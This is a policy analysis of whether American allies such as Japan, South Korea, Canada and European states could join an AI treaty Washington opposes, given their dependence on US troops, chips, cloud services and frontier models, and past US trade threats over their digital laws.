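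| Japan | About 56,600 | Regular talks with Washington since 2010 | China, then North Korea and Russia | Nothing comparable |
| South Korea | About 22,300, plus 6,000 on rotation | Nuclear Consultative Group since 2023 | North Korea | Its own large army; possibly its own nuclear weapons |
| Canada | Fewer than 1,100 | NATO membership, no US bombs | Russian bombers and missiles over the Arctic | None, but the US defends the same airspace for itself |

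The European total comes from The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). The figures for Japan and South Korea are for 30 September and come from UA.News' *Liczba amerykańskich żołnierzy przydzielonych do Korei Południowej spadła do 22 332* (2026), which relays the Korea Herald. Canada is not among the ten largest deployments in USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* (2026), where Belgium is tenth with 1,100 troops.

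**Europe** has the most plausible substitute for the American nuclear umbrella. By 2017, Germany had studied whether it could legally help pay for French or British nuclear weapons in exchange for protection, according to Good Authority. In July 2025, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. But by the usual estimates, they have just over 500 warheads between them, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile, and Britain depends on the United States for its missiles. They also do not offer other allies anything like NATO's nuclear sharing, under which American troops look after ten to twenty bombs at Büchel in western Germany, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

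**Japan** has three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, North Korea and Russia. In a 2023 survey by the security scholar Nobumasa Akiyama and his colleagues, half the respondents named China as the biggest threat, and nearly 87 per cent called the US alliance a critical pillar of national security. Nearly 70 per cent opposed Japan acquiring its own nuclear weapons. Akiyama (2026) says in *Talking Points* that Japan has "no option" but to rely on American extended deterrence.

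**South Korea** is better able to defend itself with conventional forces, but its government and the United States disagree about how well. An American general would command both countries' forces in a war, and Seoul wants a South Korean general to take over. Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul endorsed an assessment that the country could cope even if the transfer happened immediately. In The Korea Times' *Trump may view OPCON transfer as path to US troop withdrawal* (2026), Vincent Brooks, a former commander of US forces in South Korea, compared this to a student claiming he could graduate without taking the required courses. South Korean polls often find majority support for an independent nuclear arsenal, but building one would mean leaving the NPT and probably facing sanctions.

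Canada has the least reason to fear abandonment, because its air defence is so hard to separate from that of the United States. It depends on the United States more heavily for trade, so an American threat to restrict Canadian exports would be more credible than a threat to withdraw protection.

### Why allies might doubt the threat

American bases abroad serve American purposes too. Snyder called this indirect dependence. The United States does not need European soldiers to defend its territory the way Europeans need American soldiers, but it has a strategic interest in who controls Europe. Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in October 2026 that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US", according to The Straits Times.

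The Iran war made it easier to see how much the American military relies on its bases in Europe. Germany hosts the headquarters that direct American operations in Europe and Africa, and the Landstuhl hospital that treated many of the American wounded (Mint, *Pentagon pulls 5,000 troops from Germany after Merz says US ‘humiliated’*). The American military has 31 permanent bases in Europe and access to 19 other sites, according to a Congress report (cited in Hindustan Times, *Trump vs Merz and US withdrawal of 5,000 troops from Germany*). European governments had feared that Washington would remove up to 25,000 troops. By mid-November they expected to lose about 5,000, partly because Pentagon leaders had realised how much they relied on those forces for operations in the Middle East.

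That may be little more than the cut Trump had already announced to punish Merz, which had been slow to take effect. Germany hosted about 37,000 American troops in March 2026 and 37,479 at the end of September, although the Pentagon had given itself up to a year to finish the withdrawal.

In Asia, rivalry with China gives Washington a similar reason to stay. American forces would find it much harder to fight near Taiwan without their bases in Japan, and the number of troops assigned to Japan rose by almost 4,000 between December 2024 and September 2026. If Washington withdrew them because Tokyo had joined an AI treaty, it would give China a strategic victory unrelated to AI.

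Congress also makes large withdrawals harder. It has barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe without consulting allies and analysing the risks, and has restricted funding for cuts below 28,500 in South Korea. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will probably strengthen these limits. But Victor Cha, a Korea specialist at a Washington think tank, said in November that Trump could find ways around a minimum set by Congress, The Korea Times reported. Cha also said Trump saw the transfer of wartime command as a way to remove troops.

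All of this makes full abandonment over an AI treaty hard to believe, but smaller penalties like those of 2026 are more plausible. When Trump withdrew the troops from Germany, he also cancelled a planned deployment of a battalion with long-range missiles there. Washington gives up little by cancelling a deployment or half an exercise, and it breaks no treaty, but the ally's enemies may wonder how committed Washington is. An internal Pentagon email from April listed penalties with no direct connection to troops, such as reconsidering the American position on Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands. It also suggested suspending Spain from NATO, though the alliance's treaty has no procedure for doing so.

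### Does dependence change policy?

Research on whether the United States can influence other countries' UN votes has mostly looked at money. *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) analysed 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that some kinds of American aid did win votes. Aid changes from year to year, so researchers can check whether votes change with it. American defence treaties hardly ever change, and most countries that have one agree with Washington on many things anyway, so if they often vote with it, the reason could be dependence or shared interests.

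A vote in October 2025 comes closer to a test. The General Assembly calls every year for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. In 2024, 187 states voted in favour, with only the United States and Israel against. In 2025 American diplomats lobbied hard, and the result was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions. Poland, Romania, Czechia, Albania and the three Baltic states abstained, while Hungary and North Macedonia voted no. Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea voted yes again.

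Most of the NATO members that changed their votes are among those most worried about Russia, so fear of losing American protection could explain the changes. But the Americans had also argued that thousands of Cubans were fighting for Russia in Ukraine, which gave those governments a separate reason to change their votes, and Hungary's government was politically close to Trump. Abstaining on a non-binding resolution is also far easier than giving up a treaty that a government wants.

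American demands over the International Criminal Court were harder to accept. *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Judith Kelley, 2007) examines how governments responded when Washington asked them to promise not to surrender Americans to the court. Their material interests mattered, but governments that valued the court and had a strong rule of law at home were more likely to refuse. The results suggest that an ally's commitment to AI rules would matter too, although most of the states that risked losing military aid were not among America's closest allies.

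Survey experiments in Japan test whether people change their minds when they hear that a policy could damage the alliance. For *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Baron, Gibbons and Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. Everyone read a description of the nuclear ban treaty. A group of 260 read nothing more before answering whether Japan should join, and 75 per cent said yes. Another 266 first read that the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella. The other respondents read that it lacked effective verification, that it might weaken the NPT, or (falsely) that 74 per cent of people like them opposed it.

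Support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in every group, and none of the differences from the first group was statistically significant. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a five-point drop, but not a collapse in support. The arguments were strong enough to persuade some people. When Herzog and Baron, again with Gibbons, put similar ones to 1,219 Americans, support fell by almost 20 points among those who read about security or verification.

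In a 2023 survey of 1,200 people, Akiyama and his colleagues gave some respondents an article that questioned the credibility of the US-Japan alliance. This group still strongly supported nuclear disarmament. Stanford researchers found a similar pattern in 2026 when they asked Japanese people about sending forces to Iran. Arguments about the alliance had no measurable effect on support, while reminders of Japan's dependence on imported energy increased it (APARC, *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran*, 2026).

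These experiments suggest that voters are not keeping Japan out of the nuclear ban. Even among supporters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, 72 per cent of the 2019 survey's first group wanted to join. When the main organisation of atomic bomb survivors surveyed members of parliament, 117 backed joining, but only a fifth of members replied and none of them belonged to the ruling party, according to Jiji Press' *117 Lawmakers Say Japan Should Join Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2026). If dependence on the United States affects the decision, it does so mainly through ministers and officials. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog note that one former official recalled "persistent interference from the United States" when Japan was considering whether to join the treaty talks.

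None of the experiments told people that American troops would leave if Japan joined a treaty. An explicit threat might worry voters more than a general argument about the nuclear umbrella did. It might also anger them and make it harder for their government to give in publicly.

### What doubts about Washington do

Events in 2025 and 2026 gave allies strong reasons to doubt American protection. Trump repeatedly suggested that Canada should become an American state. In January 2026 he pressed Denmark, a NATO member, to give up Greenland. Denmark refused, and other European governments supported it. The dispute went beyond abandonment as Snyder defined it, because Denmark's protector was demanding part of the Danish kingdom.

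Such doubts could make an ally more careful. If it thinks Washington is looking for an excuse to leave, even a modest AI treaty might seem dangerous. European governments have tried hard to keep the Americans in NATO. At the alliance's 2025 summit, nearly all the members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, as Trump had demanded. The Straits Times gave American approval of the extra spending as one reason for the smaller troop cuts expected in November 2026. This may be evidence that meeting American demands helps to keep American protection, though the same money also prepares Europe to fight without it. Norway and Germany may also have stayed away from recent nuclear ban meetings out of caution.

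Doubts about American protection could also weaken Washington's threats to remove it, because protection that might not come in a war is worth less to an ally. And if Washington punishes allies whatever they do, obeying it over AI won't keep them safe. German military officials argued that their country had done more than other allies to support the Iran war, yet Trump singled it out for troop cuts. Four months after the Pentagon announced those cuts, Merz's government joined the leaders' call for international AI rules that Washington opposed.

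Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum a few weeks after the Greenland dispute, sees an opportunity in the rift. He argues that China used to distrust countries such as Britain because they sided with Washington on most military and economic questions, and that some distance from the United States would let them talk to Beijing more credibly about AI safety, though he admits this is hopeful. Since he wrote, Washington and Beijing have opened their own AI dialogue, so China needs other countries' help less.

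In the next few years the incentive to be careful is probably stronger. European armies still rely on American intelligence, air defence and transport, and replacing them would take many years even with the new spending. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, called the troop withdrawal "foreseeable" and said that Europeans must take more responsibility for their security, but also that the American presence was in Germany's interest, according to Hindustan Times. If an AI treaty opened for signature in 2027, most allies would be about as dependent on the United States as they are now. By the mid-2030s some Europeans might have much less to lose. Japan could not expect the same unless it changed its mind about nuclear weapons or its relations with China improved.

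## How dependence on American chips, cloud services and models works

Washington could also punish an ally over an AI treaty by restricting its access to American AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to cut foreign users off from its most capable models. The order was unrelated to treaties, but it showed allies how quickly they could lose access to AI they do not make themselves.

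Allies rely on American companies for the chips that train and run AI models, for the cloud services that rent out computing power, and for frontier models. A cut-off would work differently for each.

### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train large AI models. Even projects meant to make allies more independent use its chips. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to use a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Mistral, the leading French developer, also relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware.

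The US Commerce Department can stop chip exports by requiring a licence and then refusing it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea and Canada, buy advanced chips freely but capped sales to most other countries. Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece fell under the caps although they belong to NATO, which showed that a defence treaty doesn't guarantee a supply of chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, so the caps never limited what those countries could buy.

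Brookings expects that Washington could threaten new licence conditions on advanced chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts if middle powers tried to build AI capacity together. An AI treaty might provoke similar threats. Nvidia could also refuse to supply an ally, but it has little commercial reason to.

If the United States stopped selling chips to an ally, the chips already in the ally's data centres would keep working, but the ally would gradually fall behind over a year or two as others bought newer ones. Brookings suggests that governments could prepare by stockpiling chips, supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and training smaller models more efficiently. It concedes that none of these measures would close the gap in computing power at the frontier.

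### Cloud services

Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European providers had about 15 per cent. Japan also relies on American cloud companies, according to a Chatham House paper on national AI strategies. When Canada published its AI strategy in June 2026, it acknowledged that "government operations rely on infrastructure Canada does not own". Prime Minister Mark Carney said that foreign companies could tilt the market against Canadian ones while Canada "lacks the leverage to push back", according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

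A cloud provider can shut off a customer within hours. After Washington imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the press reported in May 2025 that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court as a whole, but the court later decided to switch to German office software.

Cutting off a whole country would be much more drastic, and a poor threat to use over a reporting treaty. Hospitals, banks and ministries would stop working along with the AI projects, and customers everywhere would start looking for other providers. Washington could more plausibly restrict only the rental of advanced AI chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to limit remote access to such chips through overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. The move was aimed at China, but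 a similar rule could cover other customers.

Without cutting off cloud services, the United States can also use the Cloud Act, a US law, to demand data that American companies store abroad. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) counts this as a further source of American leverage.

Allied governments are trying to build alternatives. Canada has joined a European network of 14 supercomputers, and its researchers will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. JUPITER offers an alternative to American cloud services, but it still runs on Nvidia chips. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, offering as much as €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at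 least €20 billion from investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026. Within a few years, an ally could probably move its most sensitive government work to domestic providers, but not its whole economy.

### Models and the Mythos case

Few frontier models come from allied countries. According to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. The Korean models were not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

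Washington can tell an American company to cut off foreign users, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations access in April 2026, and later announced that it would extend access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), recounts that less than two weeks after that announcement, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The administration also appeared to pressure OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

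The order to Anthropic was an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Brookings explains that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic decided who got access at first, and then the US government overruled it. Allied governments could ask either for access but could not insist on it. No full list of the governments that asked seems to be public, so it's hard to tell whether close allies did better than other countries while Anthropic was choosing. They did no better under the directive, which applied to all foreigners. It's also unclear why Washington relented. Allies may have complained, but an American company was also losing its American customers because of the suspension, which probably put more pressure on Washington.

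The June directive is good evidence that Washington can cut allies off, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to punish one of them, because the administration was trying to control a dangerous model. Still, a penalty against a single ally would be easier to carry out than the directive, because developers already block users in whole countries, and it would cost the developer much less revenue.

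The harm to the ally would depend on how far the best systems were ahead of cheaper alternatives, a gap Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", and on how fast the best systems were improving. A ministry or a bank could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and lose little if the gap were small. But if it were large and growing, the ally's companies and cyber defences would fall further behind every month.

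Some of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and an allied government might not trust them with sensitive work. Allies may also lose access to them. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters story from August 2026, reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models.

An American developer could also withhold a model without an order from Washington. In 2024 Meta kept new models that handled both images and text out of the European Union because it considered the regulation there unpredictable. A treaty that required testing before sale might lead some developers to do the same.

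Some of the most capable models never reach foreign users. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that companies use new systems internally before they release them, or instead of releasing them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some American models before release since 2024, but by agreement with the companies. Allies that joined a treaty without the United States could demand tests of the models sold to them, but not of a model that stayed inside an American company, even if that model worried them most. Dependence therefore gives allies a reason to want more information about American AI and a reason to fear Washington's reaction if they try to get it by treaty.

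### What American AI companies need from allies

The United States also depends on its allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply a large share of the light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers and production equipment that chipmakers need. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, made roughly four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by industry estimates. This memory sits next to the processor in an AI chip and feeds data to the processor quickly.

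If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory, within months Nvidia would have trouble shipping AI chips, because the only other large supplier, the American company Micron, could not quickly replace the lost volume. A Dutch embargo on new EUV machines would take longer to have an effect, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. The effect would come sooner if ASML also stopped servicing those machines.

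On paper, then, these allies could answer an American threat with one of their own. Several things make that difficult.

- **The exporting country would hurt itself and other allies.** Nvidia is SK Hynix's most important customer. ASML sells its EUV machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), so an embargo wide enough to reduce Nvidia's supply would hit chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea first.
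- **American technology is inside the products.** ASML's EUV machines use light sources that its subsidiary makes in San Diego. Washington could answer a Dutch embargo by stopping the export of those parts.
- **US law reaches some foreign goods.** Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain items made abroad with American technology or software, even when no American company sells them. A related rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of American components. These rules let Washington block sales, and it has no power under them to force an ally to sell. But they let it threaten an allied company's business in other markets, such as China.
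- **Customers look for other suppliers.** In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, as Liu describes. Japan eased the controls in 2023, but Korean companies had learned to buy less from it.

Japan's 2019 controls on chemical exports to South Korea are a useful precedent because both countries were American allies and Japan had a near-monopoly on some of the chemicals. Japan still gained little from the controls.

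The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines, but the European Union has no unified policy on chips. *Pax Silica*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that this reduces Europe's bargaining power.

Experts disagree about what allies should do with the leverage they have. Winter-Levy advises governments to find a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off, and thinks this would be most valuable if AI advanced quickly and the gap between the best models and the rest grew. Brookings warns against using such positions to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The two views are not far apart, because South Korea does not have to threaten to withhold memory chips for American officials to remember that it could. Their awareness of this might protect South Korea from the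 harshest penalties, such as a complete ban on chip sales, but it would do little to stop Washington from delaying access to a new model.

### How the Netherlands and Japan accepted American chip controls

Washington has already tested these suppliers' independence. ASML's Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to China expired in 2019, and the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, did not renew it. No EUV machine has gone to China since.

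In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their customers, so the Biden administration pressed both governments to adopt similar restrictions. The three countries reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules.

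Washington then went further than the Dutch had, claiming authority in October 2023 over sales of older ASML machines to some Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rules to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not South Korea.

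The Dutch and Japanese governments thus kept formal control over their exports by adopting much of what Washington wanted. They may have agreed with part of it anyway, since Japan in particular fears the Chinese military. The two governments have said too little in public for anyone to tell how much agreement, the threat of American rules and the alliance each contributed to the decision. But both countries accepted a commercial loss, which is stronger evidence of American influence than a vote at the UN.

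When Washington sought chip controls, it asked its allies to restrict sales to a rival that they also distrusted. If it opposed an AI treaty, it would instead be asking them to give up safety rules that many of them want, partly for the benefit of American companies.

Allies resist when American demands grow. IO+ reported on 3 December 2026 that Congress was adding the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict further sales and servicing of ASML machines in China, to the annual defence bill. The Netherlands and France strongly opposed it. On the same occasion, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other companies launched a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on both the United States and China. ASML has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral, and the two companies are developing European computing capacity together.

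### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Washington has organised many of these suppliers into Pax Silica, a group it leads to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to models. According to Brussels Report (2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, has presented it as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that covers AI among other things. Governments have signed three texts connected to Pax Silica.

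| Text | Date | Signatories | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at the launch, 26 by November 2026 | Cooperation on secure supply chains and trusted technology |
| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Support for regulation that favours innovation and investment |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions of what needs protection; proposed working groups |

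The founding signatories of Pax Silica included Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Union joined in June 2026, after initial opposition from France. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Greece among the members at that time.

The June statement is the most awkward of the three for an ally that wants stricter AI rules. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The actual wording, which Japan's Foreign Ministry reproduces in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is milder. Signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. A government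 could sign that and still require companies to report accidents, but it would have more trouble defending a cap on frontier training as pro-growth.

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), requires very little of them. They agree that economic security is part of national security, and that protecting the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI is a shared task. The technologies include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a significant military or economic advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy and data networks. They also repeat an earlier pledge to cooperate in protecting these technologies and infrastructure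 from "undue access, influence, or control".

They also resolved to set up five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and AI security. Officials discussed what the groups could produce in the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The group on pro-innovation policy could matter for an AI treaty, because Washington could use it to seek more specific promises against regulation.

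Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* also names the three countries. But The Standard counted ten signatories the following week, and no later announcement seems to have added any. The Europeans may have signed without publicity or been slow, so the delay is not evidence of a refusal.

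Canada has not signed Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute listed Canada and the European Union as guests of the initiative, and the EU has since joined. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault the initiative for leaving out important countries such as Canada and Mexico, which suggests that Canada's absence may not have been entirely its own choice. Canada has made none of the Pax Silica promises that Washington could hold against it if it joined an AI treaty.

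### Whether a signatory could join an AI treaty

The San Francisco Declaration doesn't forbid signatories from joining an AI treaty. It contains no clause about other agreements and creates no legal obligations, so it lacks the force of Article 8 of the North Atlantic Treaty. The June statement doesn't mention treaties either.

A reporting treaty would fit easily with the declaration, as long as governments kept technical secrets out of their incident reports. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Japan endorsed a voluntary French-led statement on sharing warnings of serious AI incidents shortly before it signed in San Francisco. An inspection treaty would be harder to reconcile with the declaration. If international inspectors, perhaps including Chinese ones, entered a Japanese data centre full of American chips, Washington could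 call that "undue access" to sensitive technology. Tokyo could reply that it had authorised the visit. The treaty's drafters could limit what inspectors see, which would reduce the problem but probably not satisfy an administration that already opposed the treaty.

The bigger risk to allies is that Washington might treat Pax Silica as exclusive even though its texts do not make it so. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, in which State Department officials wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target, according to the Jerusalem Post's version of the story, was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July and which Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had joined. The draft was undated, and Reuters could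 not establish whether officials would send it or change it first.

Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so American officials could apply the same words to a project among allies. They could certainly apply them to a new AI treaty body, especially one that included China. But Washington has so far tolerated considerable overlap. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, according to The Standard, and Kazakhstan still belonged to both groupings.

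How much the threat of exclusion matters also depends on what membership is worth. Bean, who supports Pax Silica, found few tangible results by August 2026. He mentions a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project for ports in Panama, and plans for an investment fund and an industrial park in the Philippines. Japan or Germany could do without any of those, but would find it much harder to do without Nvidia's chips or the best American models. If Washington ever made access to these chips and models depend on membership, its threat to exclude an ally would become serious.

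## Trade threats against allies' digital and AI laws

Washington has not shut any ally out of Pax Silica for regulating AI, but it has often threatened tariffs over allies' technology laws. These disputes are the closest evidence of how allies respond when the US threatens to penalize them for a digital policy. In August 2025 President Trump extended the threat to every country with digital taxes, online content laws or special rules for dominant platforms. He said he would raise tariffs on their goods and restrict their access to American chips, but he did not mention AI safety laws.

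### Canada

On 29 June 2025 Canada announced that it would repeal its digital services tax, two days after Trump ended trade talks over it. The tax took 3 per cent of a technology company's revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million a year and applied retroactively from 2022, according to Zawya's *Canada rescinds digital services tax in bid to advance trade talks* (2025). American companies would have paid most of it. Trump had called the tax a "blatant attack" and promised a new tariff within a week. The first payments were due on 30 June, but Ottawa halted that day's collection when it announced the repeal. The two countries' leaders agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025).

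They missed that date, and on 1 August Washington raised its main tariff on Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent, though most goods remained exempt under the North American trade agreement. The dispute was much worse by 20 July 2026, when Trump announced 50 per cent tariffs on some Canadian goods. In three proclamations, he accused Canada of discriminating against American cars, dairy products and alcohol. The White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026) contains the text of the proclamation on cars.

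The United States and Canada tried to reach a deal before the American tariffs began. Appleton's *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026) describes an outline deal on cars, metals and lumber that fell apart late on 21 August, after the Americans asked Canada to stop making Netflix promote Canadian programmes. Canada refused to drop its rules on Canadian and French-language content, according to Slashdot's *Canadian Streaming Content Becomes a US Trade Issue* (2026), which summarises a CBC report. The American tariffs took effect on 22 August. On 8 September Canada put its own tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods, according to Financial Express' *What is holding up US-Canada trade deal*.

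Canada thus dropped its digital tax under threat but kept its streaming content rules despite serious consequences. The streaming demand may not have been decisive, because the US made other demands too. Prime Minister Carney said the Americans also wanted to limit Canada's trade deals with other countries and keep heavy tariffs on some cars, and each side accused the other of making last-minute demands, according to HeadTopics' *LeBlanc updates advisory committee on Canada-U.S. trade talks after midterm elections*. The content rules also had stronger support at home than the tax did, especially in Quebec, where protecting French is a central political issue.

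Giving up the tax did not end American demands over digital policy. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that a group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple was still complaining in November about the Online Streaming Act and the Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay for news. By then the main obstacles to a deal were cars and metals. Trump had threatened to double tariffs on those goods to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027, according to Global News' *U.S. wants to accommodate Canada on sectoral tariffs, Trump trade czar says*. Ottawa gave little sign at the end of November that a deal was close, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Trade talks expected to continue as Canada, US move closer* (2026).

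### South Korea

The United States objected to South Korean laws that parliament had not yet passed. President Lee Jae Myung's party wanted one bill to curb dominant online platforms and another to protect the businesses that sell through them. The bills would have covered Google and Apple along with Korean companies such as Naver. American officials and members of Congress argued that the bills would burden American companies and spare Chinese ones.

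In mid-2025 South Korea's ruling party postponed the platform bills while Seoul negotiated to avoid a 25 per cent US tariff. The resulting deal set the tariff at 15 per cent. In a joint fact sheet that November, the two governments promised that laws on digital services, including platform rules, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

Washington could cite that wording against a platform law, though the wording doesn't forbid one. As far as public reporting shows, the bill on dominant platforms has not passed. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, proposed a new 15 per cent tariff on Korean goods, with 25 per cent as an alternative if talks or existing commitments proved unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The official complaint was about excess manufacturing capacity,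 but an administration angry about a platform law could still impose the higher rate.

South Korea went ahead with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The law requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must assess the models' risks and have a system for handling safety incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

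Fines under South Korea's AI law are too small to matter to Google or OpenAI. American industry groups complained about parts of the law, but Washington apparently never threatened a tariff over it. The law therefore shows that an ally can pass binding AI rules without a trade fight if companies can comply cheaply. It is unclear whether Seoul would have kept the rules under a threat like the one Canada faced.

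Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, so it gives Washington even less to object to. But in December 2025, Japan fully implemented a competition law aimed at Apple's and Google's smartphone businesses, despite complaints from American industry.

### The European Union

The European Union has resisted longest. Its Digital Markets Act restricts what dominant platforms can do to competitors, and its Digital Services Act covers online content and advertising. Washington wants the EU to stop using them against American companies. When the two sides agreed a trade deal in the summer of 2025, the EU kept both laws but accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports and promised not to make American companies pay European telecoms networks for the traffic they generate. It also left a digital levy out of its budget plans.

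In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. According to Eurocom's *САЩ заплашиха ЕС с ответни мерки заради данъци и регулации* (2025), the US Trade Representative then threatened to retaliate against European service companies if the EU kept up its fines, taxes and rules, and named DHL, Spotify, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. A week later the State Department barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online abuse.

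The Commission continued its enforcement in July 2026, fining Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*. Trump responded that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he would "immediately" open a trade investigation, CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports. Four months later, Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still calling for him to formally start the investigation.

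The US Justice Department has also tried a much milder form of pressure than a tariff. In September it applied to support X's bid to have the EU's General Court annul the 2025 fine. A Commission spokesman said he did not expect the case to affect tariff talks, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

American pressure may still have softened the EU's enforcement. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Google's July fine was about a quarter of one per cent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a separate Google fine for several days after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how many cases it has delayed or dropped for the same reason.

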